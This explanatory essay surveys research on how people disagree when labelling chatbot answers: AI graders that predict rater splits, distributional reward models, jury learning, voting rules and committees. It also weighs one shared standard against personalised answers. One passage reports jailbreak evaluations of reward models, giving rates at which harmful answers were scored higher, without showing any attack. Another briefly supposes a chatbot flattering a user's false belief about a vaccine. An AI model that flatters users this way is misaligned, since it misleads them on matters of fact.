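A developer could save money by asking several people about an item only when an AI grader predicted that they would disagree, but graders are so far poor at predicting this. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models of many sizes to estimate what share of people would choose each label in five datasets, including preferences between chatbot answers from HelpSteer2. On those preferences, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement among raters averaged only 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the set-up.

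The models did no better on pairs where raters were divided. At least a third of the raters took the minority side in each of these pairs, so always guessing an even split would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. The models' estimates were off by 20 to 29 points on average.

Ni and colleagues also trained two much smaller models on thousands of human labels. These were off by only 9 to 11 points on the divided pairs, but they may just have learned to guess near the middle, because they could barely tell which ordinary pairs would divide people. On hate speech and emotions, the small models mostly predicted disagreement better than the large ones, which suggests that human labels do help.

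Models trained to reason at length about problems with a single correct answer generally did worse on the divided items than comparable models without that training. Ni and colleagues read a sample of cases and found that the reasoning models' output usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. Prompting the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their estimates, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

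Common tests of graders can hide this weakness. If people split 60–40 on an item, a grader that always gives the majority's answer matches a random person 60% of the time, while two random people match each other only 52% of the time. The grader therefore looks better than a human rater, even though it never gives the answer that 40% of people chose. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found this effect in tests on summaries of computer code. Comparing graders with one pooled human label often made them appear to match or surpass people on items where raters disagreed.

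A more careful test has the same limit. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human label on each item with an AI label and checks whether the panel's agreement falls by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, with the best prompt for each model, the AI labels passed in 95 of 201 combinations. Omar and colleagues warn that an AI can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and they suggest repeating the test within each group.

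Using more graders doesn't solve the problem either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 AI graders with people on material in eight Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the graders agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Combining graders moved the result towards what the graders had in common. On the one criterion with a checkable answer, most of the gap closed.

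Graders may still help find items that need a closer look. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders. In the more reliable datasets, agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Some fall is unavoidable, since one answer can't match people who disagree with each other, but the fall means that models tend to disagree with people on texts that people disagree about. If a grader and a single rater give different labels, the item is a good candidate for more human labels.

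### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to store every label with an anonymous code for the rater, though this doesn't determine what the chatbot should do. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) asks developers to publish such records and notes that HelpSteer2, first released with only average scores, now includes the individual ones. Storing labels costs almost nothing, but collecting them is expensive. At a dollar each, one label on each of 10,000 pairs costs $10,000 and five labels cost $50,000. Five labels on a random tenth of the pairs and one on the rest would cost $14,000, which is enough to estimate how common disagreement is but not to identify which of the other 9,000 pairs divide people.

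A developer can also train a model to predict a range of scores instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. By their measure, hidden context accounted for 11% of the variation in scores when they trained the model on the helpfulness labels alone, 23% on the harmlessness labels alone, and 47% on both together. The conflict was therefore detectable even though the training data didn't include the instruction behind each label.

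They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of the prompts. For one of the models that predicted a range of scores, the rate was 32.1% when they used its average score and 13.4% when they used the low end of its range, which penalises any answer that some raters would probably hate. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% for the ordinary model to 66.2% when they used the low end.

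The improvement therefore came from how the researchers used the range, and using the low end is a value judgment. It gives the group that objects most something close to a veto. That seems right for instructions on making a weapon, but much less so for an answer about contraception.

AI graders can learn to predict a range too. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared four fairly small graders with the spread of human ratings on up to 14 benchmarks, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. A grader that is completely certain about an item on which people split 60–40 is about 0.40 away from them. The paper's main grader had an average distance of 0.565.

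| Method | Average distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 |
| Correction of the grader's output by Steindl and colleagues (2026), better version | 0.396 |
| Best correction of the output | 0.377 |
| Lyu and colleagues' correction inside the model | 0.352 |
| Retraining the grader | 0.338 |

Lyu and colleagues leave the grader's weights unchanged and add a small learned adjustment to its internal calculations. They also tried retraining the grader with their version of a method from *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Retraining came slightly closer to the human ratings but trained about 88 times as many parameters. Both methods need individual human ratings for training. The adjustment also requires access to the grader's internals, and an adjustment trained for one benchmark transferred poorly to others.

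The adjustment also raised the correlation with people's average scores from 0.449 to 0.579, so part of the original distance was ordinary error rather than a failure to represent disagreement. Lyu and colleagues combined the adjusted grader with human labels on a tenth of the items in two preference datasets. The resulting estimates of what people thought overall were as precise as if they had collected nearly 40% more human labels.

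A developer can also predict what particular people would say, rather than a range. In jury learning, which *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) credits to Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, a model learns to imitate individual raters, and the developer decides whose predicted votes count. Suppose older people mostly want the tired user to see a doctor and younger people mostly want the explanation. A jury of eight older and four younger people would probably choose the doctor, and reversing the numbers would reverse the result. The developer has to choose the jury openly, whereas an ordinary dataset gives the most weight to whoever happened to label the most items.

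Imitating individual raters takes a lot of data from each one. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the judgments and explanations of four raters. Giving a model fifty examples of a rater's work in the prompt had limited and inconsistent success. Training a separate add-on for each rater worked better, but a company with a thousand raters would have to train a thousand add-ons and collect enough labels from every rater to do so.

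Separate reward models for groups need less data per person, but the model for a group that supplies 5% of the labels has only those labels to train on. Group averages can also hide as much disagreement as overall averages do. Preferences varied widely within every country that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed, so a single reward model for France would go against the preferences of many French people.

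Siththaranjan and colleagues separated judgments by aim instead of by person. A reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of the jailbreak prompts, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The one trained only on helpfulness judged helpfulness correctly 72.6% of the time, but scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of the prompts. Keeping both models makes the conflict visible, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each aim.

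A developer could also choose a voting rule openly. For the three answers to the tired user, counting first choices or comparing the answers head to head selects A, while the Borda count selects B. Drawing one person's first choice at random selects A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. These rules are easy to run once the rankings exist, but it is hard to explain to the people who lose why the developer chose a rule that didn't favour them.

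Finally, the developer can send divided items to a named person or committee. Suppose five raters label each item, and an item goes to the committee whenever at least two of them dissent. This would catch 58% of the items on which the public splits 60–40. It would also catch 8% of the items on which everyone agrees but each rater makes a mistake 10% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 items are real splits and the rest are of the second kind, the committee would receive about 58 real splits and 73 items divided only by mistakes. It would need a quick way to set those 73 aside, and it would never see the other 42 real splits.

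Such a committee can try to reconcile the two sides instead of simply overruling one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites research by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues in which an AI mediator combined people's written opinions into group statements, which helped small groups find common ground on divisive political questions. This process takes far more time than clicking on the better answer, so it is better suited to setting a rule that will affect thousands of answers than to judging a single pair.

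### One standard or several answers?

Storing labels and predicting ranges does not settle whether a chatbot should give everyone the same answer. One position is that a company should publish a single standard and apply it to all users, so that people who ask the same question can expect the same treatment and anyone can read and criticise the standard. If answers varied with what the chatbot inferred about each user, a woman and a man might unknowingly get different advice about the same chest pain.

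A shared standard makes most sense when the answer affects people outside the conversation. A helpful reply would have pleased the manager in the CoVal study who wanted to avoid hiring women, but it would have harmed the women. Users' preferences, however carefully counted, don't settle whether a chatbot should help with that. A standard is also practical. Omar and colleagues point out that training and testing usually require one target per item, so what raters have in common matters more than how they differ.

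A single standard still contains somebody's values. If it comes from majority labels, people who disagree with the majority on a question lose every time it arises, and publishing the standard only lets them know that they will. Clearer wording doesn't make the standard neutral either. As Oesterling and colleagues point out, anyone who clarifies a principle about freedom, equality and brotherhood has to decide whose understanding of those words comes first.

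The opposite position is that answers should vary wherever people reasonably differ. A court has to give a defendant one sentence, but a chatbot can answer each user separately. Suppose 60% of the people who ask about tiredness want an explanation and the rest want a referral. A chatbot that always explains pleases 60% of them. If it explains to a random 60% and refers the rest, its answers mirror the population but please only 52%. If it asks users what they would find most helpful, it could please nearly all of them without making anyone else worse off. The same goes for tone, length, or whether to mention faith to someone who is grieving.

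Critics reply that the chatbot has to learn what the user wants. Asking takes time, and guessing requires personal information and invites stereotypes. The chatbot might also flatter the user. A user who believes that a vaccine is dangerous might prefer an answer that agrees, but that preference has no bearing on whether the vaccine is dangerous.

Both objections are serious when the question is factual or when other people bear the consequences. They don't defeat the idea for matters of taste, where a wrong guess does little harm and the user can correct it. It seems best to vary the answer when a choice mainly concerns the user and to hold to one standard otherwise. Many cases will be hard to place. For example, the choice between an explanation and a referral looks like a matter of taste, but it isn't one if the tired user has a serious illness.

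Anyone who wants to preserve disagreement also has to make sure that it is real. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who kept changing the score of a reply to "Hello". A model trained to reproduce the full range of ratings from labels like these would reproduce this inconsistency as if people disagreed sharply about greetings. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method can't rule out this error, because it treats both a rater's random errors and their values as hidden context.

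Asking the dissenters again after a few days would remove most of the dissents that were mistakes. Suppose two of five raters dissent. If both made a mistake that happens 10% of the time, the chance that both will repeat it is 1%. If both really disagree with the majority and report their view correctly 90% of the time, the chance that both will dissent again is 81%. This requires two more labels per divided item.

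A minority view that persists when raters judge the same case again may still not reflect a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues note that raters who are supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply sometimes judge the user's message as well. Such a rater will condemn a polite refusal because the request was vile, and will do the same if shown the case again a week later. Before treating a stable minority view as a difference in values, the developer should ask those raters what they thought they were judging.
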